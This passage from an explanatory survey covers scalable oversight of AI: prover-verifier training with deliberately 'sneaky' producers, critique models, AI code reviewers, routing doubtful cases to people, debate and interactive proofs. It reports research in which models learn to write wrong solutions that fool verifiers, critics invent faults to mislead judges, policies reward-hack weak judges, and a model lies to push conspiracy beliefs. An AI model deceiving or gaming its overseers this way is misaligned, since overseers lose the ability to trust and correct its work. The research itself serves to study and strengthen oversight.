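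Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model so that a much smaller verifier could check its work. In their main experiments the verifier had used about a thousandth as much computing power in its initial training. Instructions told the producer to be either "helpful", by writing correct solutions that convinced the verifier, or "sneaky", by writing wrong ones that did. Each round of training went like this:

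1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using examples from the original model and from the producers of earlier rounds.
2. The producer practised both roles on different problems. If the verifier gave a solution an above-average score, a helpful producer gained when the solution was correct and lost when it was wrong. For a sneaky producer it was the other way round. Solutions with below-average scores earned a fixed penalty.
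3. The new solutions, including the misleading ones, joined the examples for the next verifier.

The aim was to come close to completeness and soundness. The soundness sought here covers only misleading producers of the same kind as the helpful one, whereas classical soundness covers any producer.

Over the rounds, the sneaky producer needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and its errors became subtler. In one late example, the error was a single wrong translation of words into an equation. The helpful producer became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and much more often correct. But it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax, and suggest that developers might avoid it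 by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for the reader.

Training became unstable when the verifier was a tenth of its usual size. A verifier as large as the producer did not get harder to fool, perhaps because the producer could anticipate its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues say poorly chosen training settings could also explain both failures.

The experiment is encouraging for scalable oversight because training with a small model as the checker also helped people. But it covered only school mathematics, and 45 seconds is far less time than a specialist would spend on an important proof. People also got worse at spotting the sneaky producer's errors as training went on, although this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues say had design flaws. The method also depends on known answers, so, as in outcome grading, a solution that reaches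 the right answer by bad reasoning counts as correct in training.

### Testing a trained verifier

Before relying on a trained verifier, an overseer needs to know how often it makes each kind of error, which a single score can hide. On the steps in Hard2Verify, for example, GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 56%, which is the average of its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong ones. Pandit and colleagues also reported the harmonic mean of those two rates, which is low if either rate is low, and GPT-4.1 scored only 25%. Together the two scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 14% of the wrong ones.

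Kong and colleagues compared AI verdicts on 888 whole AI-written proofs with expert labels. They had picked proofs on which a model's repeated verdicts disagreed, so the test is harder than everyday use. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 was more balanced, accepting 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejecting 73.3% of the invalid ones. Its rejection rate fell to 55.1% when a rejection counted only if the model's reasons also matched the expert's, so about a quarter of its correct rejections rested on wrong or incomplete reasons.

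GPT-5.5 also tended to be too strict. In one analysis, it rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them for things that mathematicians would let pass, such as conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation. Across 11 models, those that were better at writing proofs tended to be better at rejecting invalid ones (correlation 0.78) but worse at accepting valid ones (−0.49). An overseer who picks the strongest problem-solver as a verifier may therefore get one that rejects too many valid proofs.

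Expert labels show that a verifier missed something, but the researchers don't control which errors the proofs contain. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses planted errors instead. The team took official solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, chose a target grade at random, and introduced flaws that should reduce the solution to that grade under the official scheme, such as an unjustified lemma or imprecise notation. This produced 48 flawed solutions.

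Two experts then graded the results. They gave the same mark out of 7 58% of the time, and were within one mark of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 AI models agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other. To produce more examples, Ospanov and colleagues had a model insert the errors and criticise its own work until the errors matched the target grade. In a sample of 50, about 83% of the intended grades were within one mark of the experts' grades.

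Planted errors may not resemble the ones AI systems make on their own, so Pandit and colleagues used only natural mistakes. Planted errors also differ from errors that a producer has learned to hide. To test a finished verifier against hidden errors, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky producers against it and counted the training steps they needed to fool it. This count roughly measures the effort an attack would take, but it cannot rule out a better attack.

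An overseer can also audit a trained verifier's decisions on the work it is grading. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, did a similar audit of programs that an AI had written to test proposed counterexamples. An expert reviewed 177 of the programs' decisions and found that 2 of the 101 acceptances and 2 of the 76 rejections were wrong.

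The 2.0% that Zouak and colleagues call a false-accept rate is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, whereas NVIDIA's 1.1% is the share of wrong proofs that its verifier accepted. NVIDIA's verifier accepted 25 of the 300 practice proofs, and two of those fell short of full marks, one because of a minor formality. Its figure on Zouak's measure would therefore be 8%, which is more useful to someone who has a proof that the verifier accepted.

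## Helping people to judge with AI critiques and assistants

An overseer who cannot judge a trained verifier's score may still be able to check a specific criticism. McAleese and colleagues describe a case where ChatGPT had to write a program that opens files only from a folder called "/safedir". The program checked whether a file's location began with those characters, which looks reasonable. A second model pointed out that another folder could have a similar name. A programmer can confirm this in seconds, because "/safedir-old" begins with the same characters, so the program would open files there too.

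The second model's comment is a **critique**, a model-written statement of what is wrong with an output, meant to help someone judge it. Critiques rely on flaws being easier to confirm than to find, as Leike says of bugs. A review with critiques goes like this:

1. A critic model reads the task and the output, then lists possible flaws and the passage each one concerns.
2. A person checks each item on the list and discards any that are wrong or trivial.
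3. The person looks for flaws the critic missed.
4. The person gives a verdict on the output.

The critic reduces the work in the second step but not the third, which a person who already has a list may be tempted to skip.

### The first experiments

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. For example, one summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game. Paid reviewers then listed every flaw they could find in other summaries. Some also saw eight critiques, with the most promising first, and could add any of these to their list with a click.

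Reviewers who saw critiques listed about 50% more flaws. To test whether they were just accepting the model's suggestions, the researchers also used misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the flaws listed with critiques to be real, compared with 73% without, so the extra flaws were mostly genuine. However, the instructions told reviewers to read only as much of the text as they needed, which left critiques plenty of room to help.

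The same study tested whether a model's critiques reveal all the flaws it can detect. A model wrote two answers to each question, and the researchers compared two ways of choosing the better one. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each answer was flawed. In the second, the model criticised both answers and people judged which valid criticism was more serious. For summaries, choosing by the estimates gave better answers than choosing by the critiques, and the difference did not shrink in larger models. The models could apparently detect some poor answers without stating a flaw that a person would accept. On addition and reading-comprehension questions, choosing by the critiques gave better answers.

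A model's estimate of an output's quality can be right for reasons that would not make a useful critique. For example, Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise the writing style of a worker whose summaries were often poor. But if a model detects a real flaw and leaves it out of its critique, the reviewer sees few criticisms and may think the output is sound.

In 2024 McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code. To get programs with known bugs, they paid contractors to plant subtle ones in code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug, tried to make sure that an existing critic missed it at least one time in three, and then ranked several critiques of the altered program. Another model learned to predict these rankings, and its predictions served as the reward for training CriticGPT.

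CriticGPT caught far more new planted bugs than human reviewers did, though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Ordinary ChatGPT also caught more than the reviewers. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones over 80% of the time for planted bugs, but only 63% of the time for mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself.

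CriticGPT also invented bugs much more often than people did. When it listed more problems, it caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. Some contractors started from CriticGPT's list, and they deleted items more often than they added them. Their reviews covered the serious bugs about as well as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented ones, so people mostly helped by removing false reports.

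In another test, CriticGPT examined answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique and, in 24% of cases, agreed that the answer deserved a much lower rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received such a low rating. This comparison exaggerates how much a critique helps the reader, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some readers may also have accepted false critiques.

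### Code review at OpenAI

CriticGPT worked on short pieces of code in isolation, while the reviewer that OpenAI now runs on all its internal code changes has to handle large projects. Earlier tools usually received only the lines that a change added or removed. If a change makes a function return distances in kilometres instead of miles, the new lines can be correct while a fuel calculator in another file still treats the result as miles. A reviewer given only the changed lines cannot find this bug. It may also flag a safety check as missing when another file already performs it.

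Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole project and run code. Usually a developer has to trade one for the other by telling the reviewer to report either every suspicion or only serious bugs it is sure of. Adding special training for code review reduced false alarms further.

By December 2025 the reviewer was commenting on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Authors changed their code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of the comments on code written by people. Engineers evidently take the comments seriously, but these figures do not measure how many bugs the reviewer misses.

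Confirming a reported bug can be slow. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade the reviewer's comments found it hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was right. Even the code's author can struggle. Trębacz describes dismissing comments at first, then discovering after an hour of close study that the reviewer was right.

The writer and the reviewer also use the same underlying model, so the reviewer may miss the kinds of mistake that Codex tends to make. As Trębacz and colleagues reduced the reviewer's computing time in tests on known bugs, its performance fell faster on Codex-written code than on human-written code.

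Trębacz reports that people have started to rely on the reviewer as proof that code is safe to deploy. So far, fewer approved changes have needed bug fixes, which suggests the reviewer prevents more bugs than people may be missing by paying less attention.

### Giving people the doubtful cases

People cannot check everything, so it makes sense for them to concentrate on the outputs that an AI checker is most likely to misjudge. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini model. An AI fact-checker searched the web and rated each sentence accurate or inaccurate. It did this 50 times per sentence, and the most common rating became its verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with the verdict, so 40 out of 50 meant 80% confidence.

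The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. People recruited online judged 80.6% correctly, based on the majority view of several people per sentence. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Giving these sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off because it was among those that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

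This method, called confidence-based routing, works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong and people are right about a good share of the cases it gets wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that neither condition held well across a wider range of questions. They compared GPT-5-mini with over 420 people on tests of expert knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. The AI alone scored 68.9% and routing scored 69.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect routing would have scored only about 78%.

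On the deception tests, the AI's confidence did not indicate whether it was right. A better way of choosing cases might have helped, because people and the AI noticed different things on two of these tests. People recognised manipulation and the signs of everyday fraud, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine work. The participants were not experts, and Xu and colleagues think specialists could do very differently on the harder science questions.

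### Choosing what to show them

The AI's work might still help people judge the doubtful cases, even though its own verdicts on them are less accurate than people's. Jain and colleagues gave nine groups of people different parts of the fact-checker's work and a tenth group no help. On the 280 doubtful sentences, the only help that raised accuracy significantly was a combination of search results and word-for-word quotations from web pages, without the AI's reasoning or verdict.

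With these quotations, people were right 79.3% of the time on sentences that the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% without help. On sentences that the AI had misjudged, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, which is not a significant difference. Also showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than the unaided group when it was wrong. People over-rely on the AI when they accept wrong advice in cases they would have judged correctly by themselves.

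Routing combined with quotations reached 91.3% accuracy overall, but practice may explain part of the gain from quotations. The people who saw quotations took part later than the unaided people they were compared with, and many may have had practice by then. When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with more practised raters, routing with unaided raters reached 90.3%. In that experiment, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the AI's full report, with its verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate than no help did.

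Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had already found a similar pattern with an older version of ChatGPT. They asked 80 people to judge claims about subjects such as Neptune's moons. The claims were hard to judge because they came from a game in which players try to fool each other. Each person saw one of five kinds of material, and the table gives the share of claims each group judged correctly.

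| What people saw | When ChatGPT's explanation was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People who saw a wrong explanation did worse than they would have by tossing a coin. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they did not notice a difference. Arguments on both sides reduced over-reliance but also made correct explanations less useful. (Debate between two models develops this idea further.)

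Overall, people were right 74% of the time with explanations and 73% with passages, and they took one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. Which kind of help makes people more accurate depends on how often the AI is right. If the rates in the table stayed the same, explanations would give better results whenever more than about 70% of them were right. ChatGPT's were right 78% of the time, so people would have done better by always accepting its verdict. As AI systems improve, explanations will therefore look better in tests of average accuracy, even if they still mislead people whenever the AI is wrong.

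### When research supports a wrong answer

People in these experiments spent at most a few minutes on each claim. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave participants much longer. They asked 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into the constructed language Lojban. The freelancers first estimated how likely each choice was to be right. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate. Half of the freelancers also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up.

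GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The participants' final answers were right on 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them. After roughly 16 hours of research each, they did no better than someone who accepted every answer GPT-4 gave. Their confidence in GPT-4's answers rose after the research even when those answers were wrong, though by less than when they were right.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. Many participants treated a lack of contradictory evidence as support for the AI's answer. One found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct.

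Finding no contradiction is good evidence that an answer is right only if a wrong answer would probably have led to one. Suppose a layperson researching hearsay rules finds no contradiction 95% of the time when the AI is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. If the AI is right on 75% of such questions, finding no contradiction should raise the layperson's confidence only from 75% to 78%. The AI's research suggestions could have made searches more likely to expose wrong answers. But for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to guide a non-expert towards the right answer.

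Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the 2022 experiment in which Bowman's team helped to define scalable oversight. In it, people who could question a language model answered exam questions better than either people or the model alone. In the transcripts from the test of factual knowledge, people were most often right when they did not question the model at all, and less often right the longer they talked to it. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. The pattern does not prove this, because harder questions may also lead to longer conversations. If this explanation is right, the method helps only while people know things that the model does not, and it will help less as models improve.

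These results come from simple methods and people without expertise, and Recchia and colleagues caution that the results show little about scalable oversight in general. But they also cite discouraging broader evidence from a 2024 review of 106 experiments, in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

### Help and persuasion

An assistant can change someone's mind without improving their judgment. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers instructed the model to argue for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. On average it shifted people's beliefs substantially in whichever direction it argued, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People who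 heard the case for the theory rated the model more informative than those who heard the case against it. An overseer's feeling that they learned something from an assistant is therefore a poor guide to whether it helped.

An assistant helps people judge when it gives them evidence that they can check without trusting it, and that would fail the check if the assistant were wrong. A quotation with a link meets this standard, because the reader can open the page and look for the words. An input that makes a program crash also meets it. A fluent explanation of why a claim is true does not, because the reader can only believe it or repeat the research. Si and colleagues give the example of a false claim that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT's argument for the claim put Torre third, and its argument against put him fifth. Both sounded convincing, and a reader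 could not tell which was right by reading them more carefully.

Evidence that can be checked helps only if people check it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which people treated fluent writing, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers took similar shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct because it passes its tests. Evidence is also of little use to people who lack the skill or time to interpret it, as many of Recchia's participants did. And an assistant that selects the evidence can leave out whatever counts against its answer.

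The 2026 study *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* reports a more encouraging result from legal work. A default judgment is a court's ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers had to decide whether each case met a series of requirements. Working alone, they were less accurate than the AI on every requirement, but with its help they were more accurate than it on most. They accepted some of the AI's wrong recommendations but caught the majority. Having a separate question for each requirement may have helped by giving them something specific to check.

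An engineer can ask an AI code reviewer for an input that triggers the reported bug, instead of a paragraph on why the code is unsafe. Running the input may take a minute, and if the bug isn't real, the code will handle it correctly. To find out whether an assistant makes human reviewers too trusting, a company can slip in programs with known bugs that the assistant misses, and compare how many of these bugs people catch with and without its help.

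## Questioning the producer: interactive proofs and debate

A verifier can also question the producer. If the producer cannot predict the questions, its answers may expose a lie that looked correct in writing, and the verifier can calculate the probability of this. The mathematical guarantees behind such checks can hold even when the producer is far more capable than the verifier.

### Checking a multiplication without redoing it

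Suppose a producer claims to have multiplied two matrices, which are tables of numbers. Each entry of the product is found by multiplying the numbers in a row of the first matrix by the corresponding numbers in a column of the second, then adding the results. If both matrices have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the usual method takes a billion multiplications. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a way to check the answer with much less computation.

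For a small example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the producer claims that the last number is 51. The verifier does the following:

1. Pick a random list of 0s and 1s, one for each column. Say it is (0, 1).
2. Multiply B by the list, which gives (6, 8).
3. Multiply A by that result, which gives (1×6 + 2×8, 3×6 + 4×8), or (22, 50).
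4. Multiply the claimed product by the original list, which gives (22, 51).

The last two results differ, so the verifier rejects the claim. When the product is correct, they always agree, because multiplying A by B first gives the same result as multiplying B by the list first.

Of the four possible lists, (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose this error, while (0, 0) and (1, 0) miss it. For any wrong product, however large the matrices, at least half of the lists expose the error. This is because the lists can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in the position for the column of one wrong entry. Switching that position from 0 to 1 changes the mismatch in the entry's row by the size of the error, so at least one list in each pair exposes it.

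After twenty rounds with fresh lists, a wrong product passes less than one time in a million. For the large matrices, this takes about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion. But the producer must not know the lists in advance. A producer who knew that the verifier would use (1, 0) could fill the second column of the product with any numbers and still pass.

### Interactive proofs

In Freivalds' check the producer makes only one claim, but in an interactive proof it exchanges several messages with the verifier and has to keep defending what it said earlier.

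Suppose an alarm sounds if either of two switches is on, and a producer says how many of the four possible settings trigger it. The right answer is three. If x and y are 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", the formula x + y − xy equals 1 when the alarm sounds and 0 when it is silent. The formula also has a value when x is 5 and y is 7, although no switch has such a setting, and the verifier takes advantage of this:

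1. The producer claims that the total is 3. It also adds up the formula for y = 0 and y = 1, leaving x open, and sends the result, x + 1.
2. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1 in x + 1, gets 1 and 2, and confirms that they add up to 3. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100 for x, say 5, which gives 6.
3. The producer sends the alarm formula with x = 5, which is 5 − 4y. The verifier tries y = 0 and y = 1, gets 5 and 1, and confirms that they add up to 6.
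4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 7, and works out x + y − xy for itself. It gets −23, and so does 5 − 4y.

Now suppose the producer claims that the total is 4. It cannot send x + 1, because the values of x + 1 at 0 and 1 add up to 3, so it might send the constant 2 instead. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and these two cross at x = 1. Unless the verifier happens to pick 1, the producer now has another false claim to defend. If the verifier picks 5, for example, the producer must defend the claim that the next sum is 2 when it is really 6. The same thing happens in the next round, and then the verifier calculates a value that contradicts the producer. The false claim goes undetected at most about 2% of the time, and the verifier can make this chance as small as it likes by choosing from a wider range of numbers.

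With two switches, anyone could try all four settings. With 100 switches there are about 10³⁰ settings, but this method takes only 100 rounds, as long as the alarm's formula is reasonably short.

A theorem that Adi Shamir published in 1992, IP = PSPACE, shows what a verifier can check by such questioning. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a producer can prove a "yes" to a polynomial-time verifier by answering its questions. PSPACE is the class that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and questions such as whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Nobody knows a short certificate for a forced win, since it would have to deal with every possible reply, but a producer can prove interactively that the win exists. The theorem puts no limit on the producer's computing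 power, so later researchers designed "doubly efficient" proofs, in which an honest producer needs only polynomial time.

### When the computation includes a person

The verifier could finish the alarm check because it had a formula to evaluate, which many tasks lack. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI system that reads hundreds of pages of company records and lists the laws the company has broken. Some steps in that task require a lawyer's judgment.

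Theorists model the lawyer as an **oracle**, a source of answers that nobody can look inside. An oracle can also stand for a database or a laboratory test. The producer and the verifier can both consult it, and it always gives the same answer to the same question. A proof method **relativizes** if its guarantees hold for every oracle.

IP = PSPACE does not relativize because the verifier needs the formula's value at inputs other than 0 and 1, such as x = 5 and y = 7 in the last step of the alarm check. A lawyer can say whether a payment was legal given that the board approved it (1) or did not (0), but the question has no answer if the board's approval was 5.

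No cleverer method can succeed with every oracle. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that some computations have no short check when the oracle's answers are random, even if the verifier can question the producer and only has to resist producers with limited computing power. The intuition, as Chen and colleagues explain, is that the result may depend on every oracle answer. For example, the result might be whether the number of "yes" rulings among a million yes-or-no rulings is odd. One false ruling reverses the result, and a verifier that repeats 1,000 rulings has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. Random rulings follow no pattern, so the verifier cannot detect the false one by comparing it with the others.

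Any method that avoids this needs an extra assumption. Debate assumes that a second model will argue for the truth. Methods with a single producer usually assume that a few wrong oracle answers would not change the result.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two models to argue in front of a person. The models take turns making short statements, and the person decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each model gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

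*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for a large change to a program. One model writes the change and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function gives the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing what it does step by step. The reviewer disputes a step that relies on a library of existing code, and the first model cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can look up the version and settle the debate without understanding the rest of the change.

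In theory, debate between perfect players lets a polynomial-time judge settle any question in PSPACE, and this result does relativize. Every question in PSPACE can be restated as who would win some game of limited length. The debaters play the game, and the judge only has to check the final position. If checking it requires a lawyer's opinion, the judge can ask the lawyer an ordinary question, without needing to know what approval of 5 would mean.

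Real models are not perfect players, though. The one that argues for the truth must also be able to find its opponent's mistake.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics questions, such as what happens to a ball on a string. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

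Prime numbers are a simple example. Computers can quickly test whether a huge number is prime, but the test does not reveal the factors of a number that isn't, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge non-prime number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that each range contains none. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which, and must guess which to challenge. The dishonest debater then divides that range into smaller ones, and so on. The debate will probably end with a tiny range that contains no factor, and the judge will side with the dishonest debater.

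A judge might learn to distrust this particular argument. Barnes and Christiano worried more about arguments in ordinary language, and described how a dishonest debater could build a misleading one. The debater picks a supporting claim that sounds reasonable and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They assume the claim, use it to support the answer, and repeat. Soon they either are defending something true or have made enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Honest arguments can also have many steps that all have to be right, so a judge cannot tell the two kinds apart by their length or structure. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can establish an argument only if the argument is short enough to search for flaws or would still hold with a few of them.

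Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing what the honest debater has to do. In their prover-estimator debate, a prover called Alice defends a claim, and an estimator called Bob only has to say how likely things are:

1. Bob estimates the probability that Alice's main claim is true.
2. Alice divides the claim into a few smaller ones, and Bob estimates the probability of each.
3. Alice picks a smaller claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim.
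4. At the end, a person judges one very small claim. Alice gains, and Bob loses, in proportion to how wrong Bob's estimates were, provided that Alice correctly said in which direction.

Suppose Alice says a huge number is prime and divides the possible factors into four ranges. Bob runs the quick test and says her main claim is false. He doesn't know which range contains the smallest factor, so he gives each a 25% chance. If Alice doesn't know either, she can't tell which estimate is too low. When she divides a range into four again, Bob gives each part about 6%. If she eventually shows that one tiny range contains no factor, Bob's estimate for it was almost right, so she gains very little even though he never had to find the factor.

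The drawback is that some true arguments fail. Bob can defeat an argument by being slightly doubtful about many steps, so Alice needs one whose conclusion does not depend on every step. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, serious flaws in a tenth of them would not change the majority. An argument is called stable if, when each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, for some small number ρ. In the drug example ρ is 4, while for a chain of 100 steps that must all be right it is 100. If Alice's only argument for a true claim is unstable, the method rejects it because it cannot distinguish that argument from an obfuscated one.

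Bob's work also grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims in each step, so Alice must divide each claim into only a few. The theorem's guarantee assumes that training finds the best strategies. The first released version had an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors found it, and a July 2026 revision corrects it.

### Experiments with debate

Researchers usually test whether debate helps by comparing it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. They assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. According to Recchia and colleagues, a 2024 experiment found that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and were less accurate as a result.

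In two experiments, human judges were right more often with debate than with consultancy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters in that second experiment were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives the share of correct judgments.

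| Subject | What the judges saw | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The gains are modest. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the judges' accuracy from below 50%, the level expected from guessing, to slightly above it. The people who heard one adviser started with higher accuracy, so they had less room to improve. Combining several judges' verdicts in a weighted vote helped more, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

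AI judges did not benefit consistently. In one of Carro's tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation, based on tests of five pairings of models on code and logic problems. Debate beat consultancy in three pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critic. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique provided most of the benefit with less computation.

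These experiments used models that had not been trained to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to write solutions to mathematics problems and to criticise them, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge's verdicts supplied the reward, and the researchers used the known answers only to measure the results. When the judge saw solutions without critiques, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With critiques, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy reached 74.7% and held up. A model trained on the known answers reached 77.3%.

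This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, its critiques grew longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long answers. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge with invented faults. A debater rewarded for exposing errors can also earn rewards by inventing them if the judge doesn't notice.

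### One producer and many rulings

Debate is little use to an overseer who has no reason to trust either model. Chen and colleagues therefore returned to questioning a single producer. In July 2026 they published methods that work with an oracle if the computation is **robust**, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong.

Suppose the company's records raise 10,000 legal questions, and the result would change only if more than 5% of the rulings were wrong. The check then has three parts:

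1. The producer writes down all 10,000 rulings and sends the verifier a short code calculated from the list. It cannot feasibly find another list with the same code, so it can no longer change its mind.
2. The producer proves that these rulings lead to the claimed result. This part needs no lawyer, because the rulings are now just data, so an ordinary interactive proof will do.
3. The verifier picks some rulings at random, has the producer reveal them, and asks the lawyer the same questions.

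A producer with a wrong result must have falsified more than 500 rulings, and repeating 60 would expose at least one false ruling about 95% of the time. Without the code in the first part, the producer could wait to see which rulings the verifier picked and tell the truth about only those.

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is natural when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could overturn would not mean much. They suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority view. This protects against occasional mistakes but may not be enough against a producer who lies. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all of its 1,000 clauses are, and three lawyers judge each clause. A producer can hide one unacceptable clause by falsifying two of the three opinions on it, and a small random sample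 of the 3,000 opinions will almost certainly miss both. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough.

The guarantee also treats the oracle's answers as correct by definition. If most lawyers misunderstand the law in the same way, the check will confirm the result that follows from their mistake. Zhang and colleagues point out that debate theory makes the same assumption, whereas their own model allows for a person making mistakes when checking.

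Another approach is to have whoever supplies the answers sign them. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) considers a laboratory that digitally signs every test result. A producer can then show the signed results to a verifier, who can tell that they are genuine without repeating the tests. This requires neither an honest opponent nor a robust computation, but the overseer has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results and keep its signing key secret.

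### Rewinding the producer

Whoever runs an AI model can save its exact state, ask it a question, then restore the saved state and ask something else, and the model will have no memory of the earlier question. This helps the verifier, who could not do the same with a human witness. Barnes and Christiano had already proposed a similar method for dealing with ambiguity in debates, saving a copy of a debater after each statement so that the opponent could later ask the copy what it had meant.

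Guan and colleagues build a complete method on this, which they call a rewindable interactive proof. Detectives question two suspects in separate rooms so that neither can fit their story to the other's. Rewinding achieves much the same with one suspect. For a robust computation, it works like this:

1. The producer carries out the whole computation and records every step, including each question to the oracle and the answer. It stores the record in an encoded form that spreads each piece of information widely, so that changing even one step alters a large part of the code.
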